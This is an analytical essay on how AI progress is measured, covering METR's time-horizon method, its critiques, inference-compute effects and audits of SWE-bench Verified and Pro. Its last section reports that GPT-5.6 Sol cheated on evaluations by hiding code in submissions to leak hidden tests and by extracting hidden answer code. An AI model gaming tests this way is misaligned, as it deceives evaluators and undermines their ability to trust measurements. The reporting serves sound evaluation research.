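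Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast faster progress on benchmarks than the rest, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The group with longer timelines did slightly better, by a margin that could easily be chance. A year of results on five benchmarks had therefore done little to show which group's timeline was right. According to Epoch AI, one reason is that people can hold long timelines because they distrust benchmarks as a guide to progress, without expecting scores to rise slowly. Its reviewer also has doubts about RE-Bench, because its tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code and many pieces of work at once.

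## The time horizon as a measure of agency

The number that settled Wyeth's bet came from an attempt to fix a problem with ordinary benchmarks. Developers usually write a benchmark when models do badly on it, and within a few years models solve nearly all of it. Comparing a model from 2019 with one from 2025 then means comparing scores on different tests. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview recorded in September 2025, METR researcher David Rein explained that he and his colleagues wanted a single scale to cover all those years, and they chose the time that tasks take people.

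Rein also wanted to explain why models can solve International Mathematical Olympiad problems but fail at errands only slightly harder than booking a flight. Benchmark writers often look for questions that fewer and fewer people can answer, which mostly rewards expertise. METR times people who already have the relevant expertise, so a task counts as hard only if it takes those people a long time. Rein's tentative intuition was that this time roughly tracks the number of actions a task requires, and so comes closer to measuring agency. Even if he is right, the time horizon measures competence at long tasks, which is only one of the things people mean by agency.

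### How METR builds the number

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses 170 tasks. The shortest 66 are single steps that take a person between one and 30 seconds, such as choosing which of four files probably contains a password. Another 97 come from HCAST, METR's collection of software, machine-learning, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks, and take from a minute to 30 hours. The last seven are the eight-hour research problems of RE-Bench. A typical one-hour task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. One eight-hour task is to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30.

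To find out how long tasks take people, METR paid professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt them, with bonuses for succeeding and for being quick. The roughly 800 attempts took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts, which keeps one very slow person from dominating the result. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. METR's researchers had to estimate the times for 21 tasks.

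Each AI model then attempts each task about eight times, inside a scaffold that lets it run commands, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a human and h is the model's 50 per cent time horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half. The slope β determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer.

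Suppose a model has a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.7 per doubling. An 8-hour task is one doubling longer than the horizon, so the chance of success is 1 ÷ (1 + e^0.7), or about 33 per cent. An 80 per cent chance means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. Dividing that by 0.7 gives about 2 doublings, so the 80 per cent horizon is about two doublings shorter than 4 hours, or 1 hour. Kwa and colleagues found similar ratios in real models, with 80 per cent horizons between a quarter and a sixth as long as the 50 per cent ones.

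The last step is to plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and o3, from 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. The line implied that the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95 per cent interval of 166 to 240 days. With 80 per cent horizons, the doubling time was 204 days.

### What a four-hour horizon means

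In January 2026 Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's main authors, listed common misreadings of it in a note for METR. The horizon is the amount of human labour an AI can replace half the time, not how long the AI can work by itself. When models succeed, they are usually much faster than people. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, makes the same distinction. A model with a four-hour horizon might finish a job that takes a person four hours in twenty minutes, while one with a ten-minute horizon might run for two days and produce nothing.

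A four-hour horizon also doesn't mean that people can safely hand over any shorter job. Kwa pointed out that some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98 per cent of the time. On the invented curve above, the 99 per cent horizon would be about two and a half minutes, but that figure would be unreliable. Kwa estimated that measuring a 99 per cent horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in each band of lengths, and that almost none of them could have faulty marking.

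The 50 per cent is also an average across tasks, though it is easy to misread as the chance of success on each one. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. If repeated attempts were independent, a model's attempts at a task should have all succeeded or all failed in about 60 per cent of model-task pairs. The actual figure was 83 per cent. A model tends to succeed consistently at some four-hour tasks and fail consistently at others, so retrying a failed task helps less than the average success rate suggests.

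The time horizon counts every failed attempt as zero, so it doesn't distinguish between causes of failure that matter for agency. Kwa and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4 kept repeating an unsuccessful action in 12 of the 31 failed attempts they read, while OpenAI's later model o1 did so in only 2 of 32. But o1 abandoned the task early or submitted an answer without checking it in 16 of its failures, compared with 8 for GPT-4. The comparison is rough because o1 was failing at harder tasks, but it shows that a longer horizon can come from better recovery after mistakes, greater skill or greater persistence. We can't tell which from the horizon alone. The horizon is even less informative about autonomy, because someone else chose the task and wrote the instructions, and the model had permission to do whatever the task required.

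### METR's checks against more realistic work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs, so METR tried to find out how much this mattered. It scored the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks for "messiness", giving one point for each of 16 features common in real work, such as a changing environment, a resource that can run out, or a need to coordinate in real time. The mean score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8. METR estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

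Among tasks of the same length, each extra point of messiness lowered success by about 8 percentage points. But between January 2023 and May 2025, success on tasks under an hour rose by 40 percentage points in both the messier and the cleaner half. Messiness seems to have lowered performance without slowing its growth. However, the evidence covers only tasks much less messy than the research paper. If the linear trend continued, going from 3 points to 11 would lower success by about 65 percentage points, which is more than most models' success rate to begin with. That may overstate the effect, because the features were chosen partly for being hard for current models.

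METR also applied its method to SWE-bench Verified, which comes with estimates of how long each problem would take an engineer who knows the code. Horizons there doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The time estimates probably explain much of the gap. When METR's contractors tried four problems labelled as taking under 15 minutes, they needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. If the estimates are too low for easy problems, weak models get horizons that are too short, and later growth looks too fast.

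A further check used real work from one of METR's own code repositories. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the AI models' success matched what the contractors' times would predict, not the maintainers'. One job was to add simple comments to ten files. A maintainer took about five minutes and a contractor took 93, while three models never fully completed it in about 30 attempts. If those ratios held generally, a four-hour horizon would correspond to 13 to 48 minutes of work for someone who already knew the code. The ratios come from only four jobs, and the models are now old, but an employer comparing an AI with an experienced employee should expect a shorter effective horizon than the published one.

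METR's human times also make tasks look shorter than they are, because METR discards failed attempts. It does so because people often gave up for reasons that would not apply to a model, and its payments encouraged them to move on to easier tasks. The effect is greatest for long tasks, where fewer than half the human attempts succeeded. When METR applied its own formula to its contractors, they had a horizon of only about an hour and a half, although METR was willing to pay them for up to eight hours a task. METR thinks that figure is artificially low. Still, "a four-hour horizon" should not be read as the ability of a person who reliably completes four-hour tasks, since few of METR's contractors did.

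### Current readings and the 16-hour ceiling

METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In his note for METR, Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The top of the interval is 11 times the bottom, which is about three and a half doublings, or more than a year of progress at one doubling every four months. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because all of them attempt the same tasks and an unusually easy set raises every score. Even so, Kwa saw little point in caring whether a new model was 10 or 20 per cent ahead of the last one.

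The intervals widen as models improve because fitting the curve requires failures as well as successes. To locate a 50 per cent horizon, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model completes about half the time. Once a model passes nearly everything, the horizon depends on a few very long tasks, most of which have no timed human attempts. In May 2026 METR gave Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of "at least 16 hours" and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. *The Customer Is the Builder* follows METR's rule and leaves models above 16 hours out of its trend lines. This keeps very noisy values out of the trend, but it also excludes the models that would give the earliest evidence of a change in the trend.

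METR responded in November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, and "about a working week" is probably best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

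### Whether time measures difficulty

In his 2025 essay *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, Adam Scholl questions whether difficulty can be measured in time. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it makes little sense to call Amundsen's achievement three-fifths as hard. Tasks can be hard because they need physical labour, calculation, persuasion or a new scientific idea, and Scholl doubts that hours can be a common unit for all of these. He also argues that a measure of agency ought to help explain how humans differ, since humans are the only decent agents we know, and he can't think of any useful sense in which Isaac Newton had a long time horizon.

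One commenter replied that this check is unfair. Working memory limits human thought and varies between people, so it is a good guide to human ability. Among aliens with far larger working memories, it might predict almost nothing, because other limits would matter more. Similarly, a measure that fails to separate Newton from his neighbours might still separate one AI model from another. Scholl accepted that AI minds may need different measures, but answered that nobody yet knows which ones, and that humans remain the main evidence about agents.

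METR's researchers concede much of the broader point. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Rein for AXRP, observed that solving a simple differential equation seems harder than multiplying two-digit numbers, but may take about as long for people who know how. Rein replied that METR wants to leave out difficulty that comes from expertise. That is a reasonable choice for a measure of agency, but it means that a four-hour horizon does not measure how intelligent a model is.

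Kwa adds in his note for METR that time horizons differ by orders of magnitude between kinds of work. They are similar for mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight, partly because models are poor at processing images. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success, though price should roughly follow hours of work. Kwa wrote that he still did not know why.

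Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the time people need for METR's tasks predicts how difficult those tasks are for AI. They used item response theory, a method examiners use to estimate candidates' ability and questions' difficulty from the same set of answers. They estimated how hard each task was for the 26 models and compared this with how long it took people. Across the whole range, from seconds to about a day, longer tasks were generally harder, but between 2 and 30 minutes difficulty barely increased with length.

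As a result, equal steps on METR's chart don't always represent equal progress. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The new curves mostly change the estimates for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, from around the time of GPT-4, and some of the new estimates fall outside METR's 95 per cent intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide. The new curves also predicted success slightly better on tasks that Nguyen and Fithian had held back from the fitting.

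Nguyen and Fithian's most interesting result is that the ability scores their method gives to models, once rescaled, match METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than their own improved horizons do. METR may therefore have been measuring models' general ability on its tasks quite well, even though the label "hours" was less accurate. This would only partly answer Scholl, because Nguyen and Fithian assume that each task has one difficulty and each model has one ability, and they don't test this assumption against a richer description.

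They also assume that the tasks are representative of real ones and that human time means the same thing for every task. They say many earlier critiques concern assumptions like these, and they list Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR Graph* (2026) among the critiques of METR's paper. The relation between time and difficulty is often weaker outside METR's software tasks. They cite METR's finding of a low correlation for questions about videos, and a study by Mertens and colleagues that found human time a poor predictor of AI success across many kinds of economically relevant work. So Scholl seems right that hours are not a universal unit, though they are useful for software tasks as long as nobody concludes much from the steps between 2 and 30 minutes.

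### Tasks that a program can mark

Every task in the original suite has an answer that a program can check. Scholl thinks this makes the suite unlike the problems that matter most, since many problems are problems because nobody knows what a solution would look like. He thinks checkable problems tend to be easier, because much of the thinking is already done once someone knows exactly what counts as a solution. He adds that developers can most easily train a model on such problems, by rewarding it whenever the checker accepts its answer. Scores on them may therefore overstate what models can do on other problems.

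Kwa largely agrees. In his METR note he wrote that any task a program can mark can become a training exercise, so a benchmark avoids overstating real performance only if its tasks are more realistic than those AI companies train on, which is hard. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), another analysis of METR's data, also notes that the tasks come from the area where this kind of training works best. Rein told AXRP that the concern was legitimate, but gave a reason not to dismiss software results. If the methods developers use for software are general, companies may find it relatively easy to apply them elsewhere once there is money in doing so.

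Commenters on Scholl's essay disagreed about what the messiness scores add. One argued that the scores matter for judging a model's ability at a given moment but not the trend, since models had improved at similar rates on messier and cleaner tasks. Another replied that METR had no very messy tasks, and that its other checks also used verifiable software work. Both are right about the data, so the trend on open-ended work is unknown.

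The November 2026 update tested some of that work. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks are close to AI research, in which someone has to decide which question is worth asking, so the failures support Scholl's suspicion more strongly than anything in the 2025 paper. But the results cover only one point in time, so they don't show whether models are improving, and a count of zero useful designs doesn't show how close the models came.

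Some companies now publish figures on how AI performs in their own work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's chart greatly overstates the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. He reports that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 per cent success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. This is the right kind of evidence, because the tasks came from people who needed the work done. But it may understate progress if staff gave the models harder tasks as the models improved, a problem that a fixed set of tasks avoids.

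### From simple skills to transformative ones

The people who follow the time horizon most closely want to know when AI will be able to automate AI research or cause a catastrophe. Scholl compares predicting this from METR's tasks to predicting the moon landing from Stone Age canoeing records. He expects simple abilities to arrive before transformative ones, so a model that can't control a cursor probably can't redesign itself either. But knowing when models learn to control a cursor may help very little in predicting when later abilities will arrive. It would help more if both abilities lay on one continuous scale, and he sees no particular reason to think they do.

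Defenders of the time horizon reply that a trend can be useful before anyone understands why it holds. One commenter compared it to scaling laws, which describe how a language model's prediction errors shrink as developers add data and computing power. No basic principle guarantees that smaller errors will produce useful skills, but they have done so repeatedly. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* also takes the clear trend line as a sign that METR is measuring something real. Scholl answered that the evidence for scaling laws is stronger, and that even scaling laws leave it unclear when particular abilities will arrive.

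The defence works best for the growth rate, which depends much less than any single horizon on METR's method of calculation. Suppose horizons double every four months for three years, which makes nine doublings, and a different way of fitting the curves then lowers the latest horizon by 30 per cent but leaves the earliest unchanged. This removes about half a doubling, leaving 8.5 in 36 months, or one every 4.2 months. The doubling time has changed by only 6 per cent. This is why Kwa defends the growth rate in his METR note, while admitting that any one model's horizon is imprecise. He also reports a colleague's warning that METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025 if its estimates for the longest tasks are systematically wrong.

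Forecasts depend heavily on that slope. Kwa and colleagues calculated that getting from o1's horizon of 39 minutes to one month of work (167 hours) would take about eight doublings, or 4.8 years at the rate they used. If o1's true horizon were half as long, the date would be only 0.6 years later, but if the doubling time were twice as long, it would be 4.8 years later.

Kwa considered the most important results to be that the time horizon doubled every six to seven months and that this implied a one-month horizon in 2030. If the press figures from November 2026 are right, going from a 40-hour week to a one-month horizon of 167 hours would take about two doublings, or seven and a half months at 3.6 months each, so the one-month horizon would arrive in 2027. The 2025 paper had said that the faster pace of 2024 and 2025 could bring the date forward to 2027 or even late 2026. So growth has remained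 exponential, as the commenters expected, but at a rate that makes the central forecast about three years too late. The trend was observed without a theory to explain it, so there was no way to predict this change from the trend alone.

It is also unclear what a time horizon of months or years would mean. Most human projects that last months involve other people, while METR's original tasks are all self-contained. Kwa says there is no right answer to whether a three-year horizon means that an AI could do a person's three-year project with normal supervision or with none. He also notes that a system that could do everything human experts can would have an infinite horizon, which is a reason to expect the horizon's growth to speed up at some point. In the AI Futures forecasting model, different assumptions about that acceleration move the predicted date of the first automated programmer from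 2028 to 2050.

One commenter on Scholl's essay said the evidence had made him slightly more confident that time horizons predict progress on software tasks, and that doubling times of under ten months are common across several kinds of work. He thought he had learned approximately nothing about when AI would be able to take over the world or invent new science. He did think the benchmark was informative about the automation of AI research, which is a reasonable exception, since much of that research is software work.

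### How much computing a model may use

A trend line also assumes that each generation of models had a similar chance to show what it could do. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a test normally limits how many they may use on each attempt. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, raised those limits for up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. For the five benchmarks in their main experiment, the average gains were as follows:

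| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench, work at a command line | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software problems | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench, medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

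On FrontierMath, the two older models stopped improving early as the budget grew, while most of the later ones kept improving. A test with one fixed budget can therefore understate the abilities of new models more than those of old ones, which would make progress look slower than it is.

METR's tasks were not among the seven benchmarks, so the effect on time horizons can only be inferred. The small gains on software problems suggest that it would be modest, and Kwa and colleagues reported in 2025 that most of their models had stopped improving long before they reached their token limits. But METR's suite also includes cybersecurity, and on the Institute's own set of 71 cybersecurity tasks all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. There was also plenty of room to spend more on METR's models, since over 80 per cent of their successful attempts cost less than a tenth of what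 a human expert would have earned for the same work.

Giving a model more computing power does not always make a test a better measure of agency. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit an answer up to 999 times, and in half of the main experiment they told the model each time whether it was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts raised scores by 25 percentage points with this feedback and only 9 without it. People who give a model a real problem usually can't tell it whether each answer is right. Even without feedback, the model got credit for any correct submission, even if it later replaced that answer with a wrong one.

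McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators report performance at a range of budgets and state exactly what help the model had. A time horizon reported this way would be a curve. The same model might have a horizon of two hours when allowed to spend $5 on a task and nine hours when allowed to spend $500.

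## What happened when coding benchmarks became targets

A larger token budget can raise a model's score without changing the model. Developers can also raise the score by changing the model in ways that help more on the test than in the work it is meant to represent. Coding benchmarks are a good place to look for such changes because AI companies have openly competed on them for years and several groups have rechecked the results.

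A coding score can mislead in four main ways. Test problems can appear in the training data, so the model partly remembers the answers. Developers can train on the kinds of task the test contains, which gives the model a real but perhaps narrow skill. The scoring program can fail good work or pass bad work, even before anyone optimizes for the benchmark. And the model can trick the scoring program, which is close to the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law.

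### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its problems from bug reports and feature requests in 12 open-source Python projects. A developer had already resolved each one with a change to the code, known as a pull request. The model gets the text of the report or request and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to write its own change. A program then runs tests that the model can't see. Some of the tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The rest already pass on the old code and are run again to check that the change hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

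Many of the original problems were vague, or had tests that a correct answer could fail. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers on each problem, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark in AI 2027's forecast of 85 per cent. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. In February, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit to determine whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the test.

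The auditors took 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers examined each one. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent. Most often, the tests required details that the problem never mentioned. In one case, the tests import a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentions, so a model that fixes the bug with a function of another name fails. In another, the original developer had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests check all three although the description covers only one.

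There are 82 flawed problems, or 16.4 per cent of the 500. If nobody could pass them without inside knowledge, the highest score possible without it would be 83.6 per cent, and the best model was already within three points of that. The true number may be higher, since the auditors looked only at problems that o3 had trouble solving. Epoch AI had confidently estimated the share at 5 to 10 per cent, partly because project maintainers had accepted the fix behind every problem. But the tests written for a good fix can still be a poor check on other fixes.

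Tests that reject correct answers lower scores, so they can't explain a rise, but what a model remembers from its training can. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them needed a setting called edit_only, which isn't explicitly specified in the problem description, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced the setting. The 31 problems make up 6.2 percentage points of the score, slightly more than the best score's gain over the previous six months, though OpenAI doesn't show that memory explains all 31 solutions.

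To see how common this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each problem for up to 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix or exact details of the wording for at least some problems. In one case Gemini did this when given only the problem's identifier.

OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark no longer reflected meaningful gains in real software work, and stopped reporting scores on it. The evidence supports a weaker conclusion, because OpenAI doesn't estimate how many points came from memorization. It found that all the models tested had been exposed to some of the problems in training, and saw signs that this exposure made them more likely to solve those problems. The Decoder mentions a possible strategic motive, since a contaminated benchmark can inflate the scores of a company's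 rivals, especially open-source ones. But OpenAI's own model had also memorized answers, which makes the finding hard to dismiss as self-serving.

### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the company Scale AI. When OpenAI had questioned models, it had found rarer and milder signs that they remembered tasks from this benchmark than from the earlier one. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, described the new benchmark as a clearer signal of advanced coding ability. But the best score on its public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent within eight months, and in July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of this benchmark too.

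OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents with access to the code then investigated each one several times, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each task. The researcher and agents judged 200 tasks to be broken, while the engineers judged 249 to be. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

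| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Public tasks | 500, all in Python | 731, in four programming languages |
| Rise in best score before the audit | 74.9% to 80.9% in six months | 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months |
| Tasks found flawed | At least 82 (16%) | 200 or 249 (27% or 34%) |
| Signs of memory | Original fixes or exact wording, from every model tested | Rarer, and no complete fix |

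The best model's score of 80.3 per cent is oddly high for a benchmark with so many broken tasks. If 30 per cent are broken, passing every sound task would earn only 70 per cent, so the model must also have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of these are easier because of their flaws. In 9.4 per cent of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix can pass. On other broken tasks, the model may have guessed or remembered the unstated requirement.

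Broken tasks still can't account for the whole rise. Even if the early model had failed all of them and the latest one had passed them all, that would explain 30 of the 57 points, and the other 27 would have come from sound tasks. The audit can't show whether those 27 points reflect general progress in programming or training aimed at this style of problem.

### Whether maintainers would accept the code

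The audits checked whether the tests were fair to a model that had fixed the problem. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (METR, 2026) examined whether passing the tests was enough. METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project's code, from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by AI models and 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier. METR didn't tell them which were which.

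The maintainers accepted 68 per cent of the human changes, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68 per cent. Suppose a model passes the tests on 60 problems out of 100, and the maintainers would accept its work on 24. Its adjusted score is 24 ÷ 68, or about 35 per cent, which is 25 points lower than its test score. The average gap across the five models was 24 points. Even with the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half the changes that passed the tests.

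Some of the rejected code was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Some broke other parts of the software, and some did not fix the reported problem at all. The reasons for rejection changed between models, which a single pass rate does not show. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the share of acceptable changes barely rose, but many attempts went from failing the tests to failing only on code quality.

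The gap measures the error someone makes by reading "60 per cent on SWE-bench Verified" as "can do 60 per cent of these jobs without further work from me". METR doesn't claim that it shows a limit on what the models can do. The models had one attempt each, while a human developer usually revises a change after comments, and better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also well behind current ones.

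The gap between test scores and acceptance by maintainers may not come from companies aiming at the benchmark, because a test of what code does would have missed bad style in 2023 as well. If targeting did damage, the gap should widen over time. Test scores did rise 9.6 percentage points a year faster than acceptance, but with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and it reversed in one of the three projects. METR calls this weak evidence that the gap is growing, which seems right, though we can be confident that the gap exists.

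### Fourteen tasks between one and four hours

METR's measure has faced similar suspicion. In December 2025, *How to game the METR plot*, an essay on LessWrong, pointed out that the leading models of 2025 had time horizons of one to four hours, and that only 14 of METR's tasks fell in that range. METR had also published a short description of every task in HCAST, the collection that supplies most of its tasks. Most tasks of about this length were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning exercises. A company that wanted a longer horizon could write practice problems on the same topics or buy them from a data vendor.

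The essay argues that METR measures exactly the skills companies are working on hardest, so the trend may not carry over to other work. It doesn't accuse anyone of training models on these skills just to improve their results on METR's chart. Companies want the skills anyway, and OpenAI had been open about training its Codex models for them. If the trend doesn't carry over, the horizon would still be accurate for the tested tasks, but it would be a mistake to treat it as a measure of general competence.

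Uneven training may also explain an odd early result. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of 59 minutes, although it succeeded on about 60 per cent of tasks lasting one to two hours. Only six tasks lasted between two and four hours, and the model failed all of them, which pulled the fitted curve down. Most of the six were cybersecurity contests, and the author suspects that Anthropic had avoided training on cybersecurity because of its dangers. If so, the published horizon partly reflected that decision.

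The author then reproduced the exponential trend using only each model's overall success rate. This works because the author held the slope of the logistic curve fixed at 0.7, and with a fixed slope and a fixed set of tasks, the fitted horizon depends only on the total number of passes. We can therefore estimate how much a little extra training would lengthen the horizon. Fourteen tasks cover the two doublings from one hour to four, which is about seven tasks per doubling. One extra pass therefore lengthens the horizon by roughly a seventh of a doubling, or 10 per cent, and seven extra passes double it. METR fits the slope as well as the horizon, so passing a very long task can lengthen the horizon by more than this.

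One METR employee, speaking personally, replied that curves other than the logistic also give an exponential trend, because the tasks' lengths are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and models' overall success rates have been rising at a roughly steady pace. Another commenter had redone the analysis without assuming any particular curve, and found a similar trend with wider intervals. The essay's author largely accepted this. Nguyen and Fithian's later reanalysis also suggests that the choice of curve is a minor worry, because the old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest models.

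The small number of tasks is harder to defend. A co-author of METR's original paper agreed that it was one of the main reasons people overrate or misread the time horizon. Another commenter argued that the conclusion rests on six years of data and on similar trends in other datasets, and that the 14 tasks affect only the latest part of the trend. Someone replied that people want to know about the latest part. Both have a point, since the long-run growth rate is better supported than any recent model's horizon. None of the replies resolves the worry about topics, because a curve fitted to cybersecurity and machine-learning tasks describes progress only in those fields.

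METR later enlarged the suite in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), increasing the number of tasks that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It also changed or removed tasks with confusing instructions, faulty scoring or easy opportunities to cheat. Models soon reached the limit of what this suite could measure, too. According to The Decoder, only five of its 228 tasks take 16 hours or more.

### Whether publishing the measure encourages more agency

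Even an accurate measure might be a bad target. One commenter on LessWrong found METR's figures very helpful for thinking about timelines, but thought they were close to the last thing AI companies should optimise. A model with a long time horizon can act competently over long periods, and METR's tasks resemble AI research, so a company that competed on this score would be building the systems that safety researchers worry about most. The commenter assumed companies ran similar tests in private, but thought a public figure for comparing their models added to the risk.

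In a personal reply, a METR researcher argued that the public and policymakers learned more from what METR published than the companies did. The companies already believed in recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that build better AI systems, and were openly aiming for it, while the public did not believe in it. If the main effect had been to attract investment in self-improving AI, the researcher said, companies would be asking METR how to make their models more agentic, business customers would choose between models by time horizon, and company roadmaps would include a 16-hour horizon by a given quarter. Shared targets of that kind probably sped up progress in computer chips, but the researcher thought they would be much harder to set for time horizons.

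METR has made some choices that discourage companies from competing on its benchmark. It doesn't colour the models on its chart by company or publish a leaderboard, it keeps many tasks private (mainly to protect the test), and it publishes the number with caveats and a discussion of risks. It could go further by publishing less often, seeking less publicity or making a worse benchmark. The researcher found none of these options appealing at the time, though they might become so.

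Another participant, who wrote as someone inside an AI company, thought outsiders exaggerate how much companies care about benchmarks. Most of the hundreds of millions of people who use their products have never heard of these scores. The participant said the company had reasons to care about long tasks and AI research, but METR's benchmark "has nothing to do with it".

If that is true, METR deserves little blame for the push towards agency, and companies would train for long software tasks even if METR published nothing. The time horizon could then rise faster than performance on other kinds of work without anyone trying to game it. The chart has still affected opinion. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called the benchmark many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal. *How to game the METR plot* speculates, without inside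 knowledge of those decisions, that the chart also influenced large investments. Neither discussion shows what companies would have done without it.

The METR researcher also offered the reassurance that more agentic models had misbehaved somewhat less than expected, particularly in seeking power. METR's own evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol makes this less reassuring.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

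In June 2026, in *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol*, METR (2026) reported that the model had cheated more often than any other public model tested with the same scaffold. METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The time horizon then depended on what METR did with such attempts:

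| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest value is about 24 times the lowest, which is more than four and a half doublings. At one doubling every four months, the choice of scoring rule makes as much difference as a year and a half of progress.

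METR's usual rule counts any task on which the model cheated as a failure, though the model might have solved some of them honestly. So 11.3 hours is probably too low an estimate of what it could do within the rules. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that this figure would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. Counting the cheating attempts as successes gives the model credit for defeating the test. Excluding them would be reasonable if the tasks it cheated on were like the others, but a model may well cheat more on tasks that are hard to solve honestly. Doing so also leaves no data for several of the long tasks that determine where the curve falls, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

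METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing ones. This means METR used the trend to interpret a measurement that was supposed to test it. METR adds that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so part of the spread may reflect how METR set up the test.

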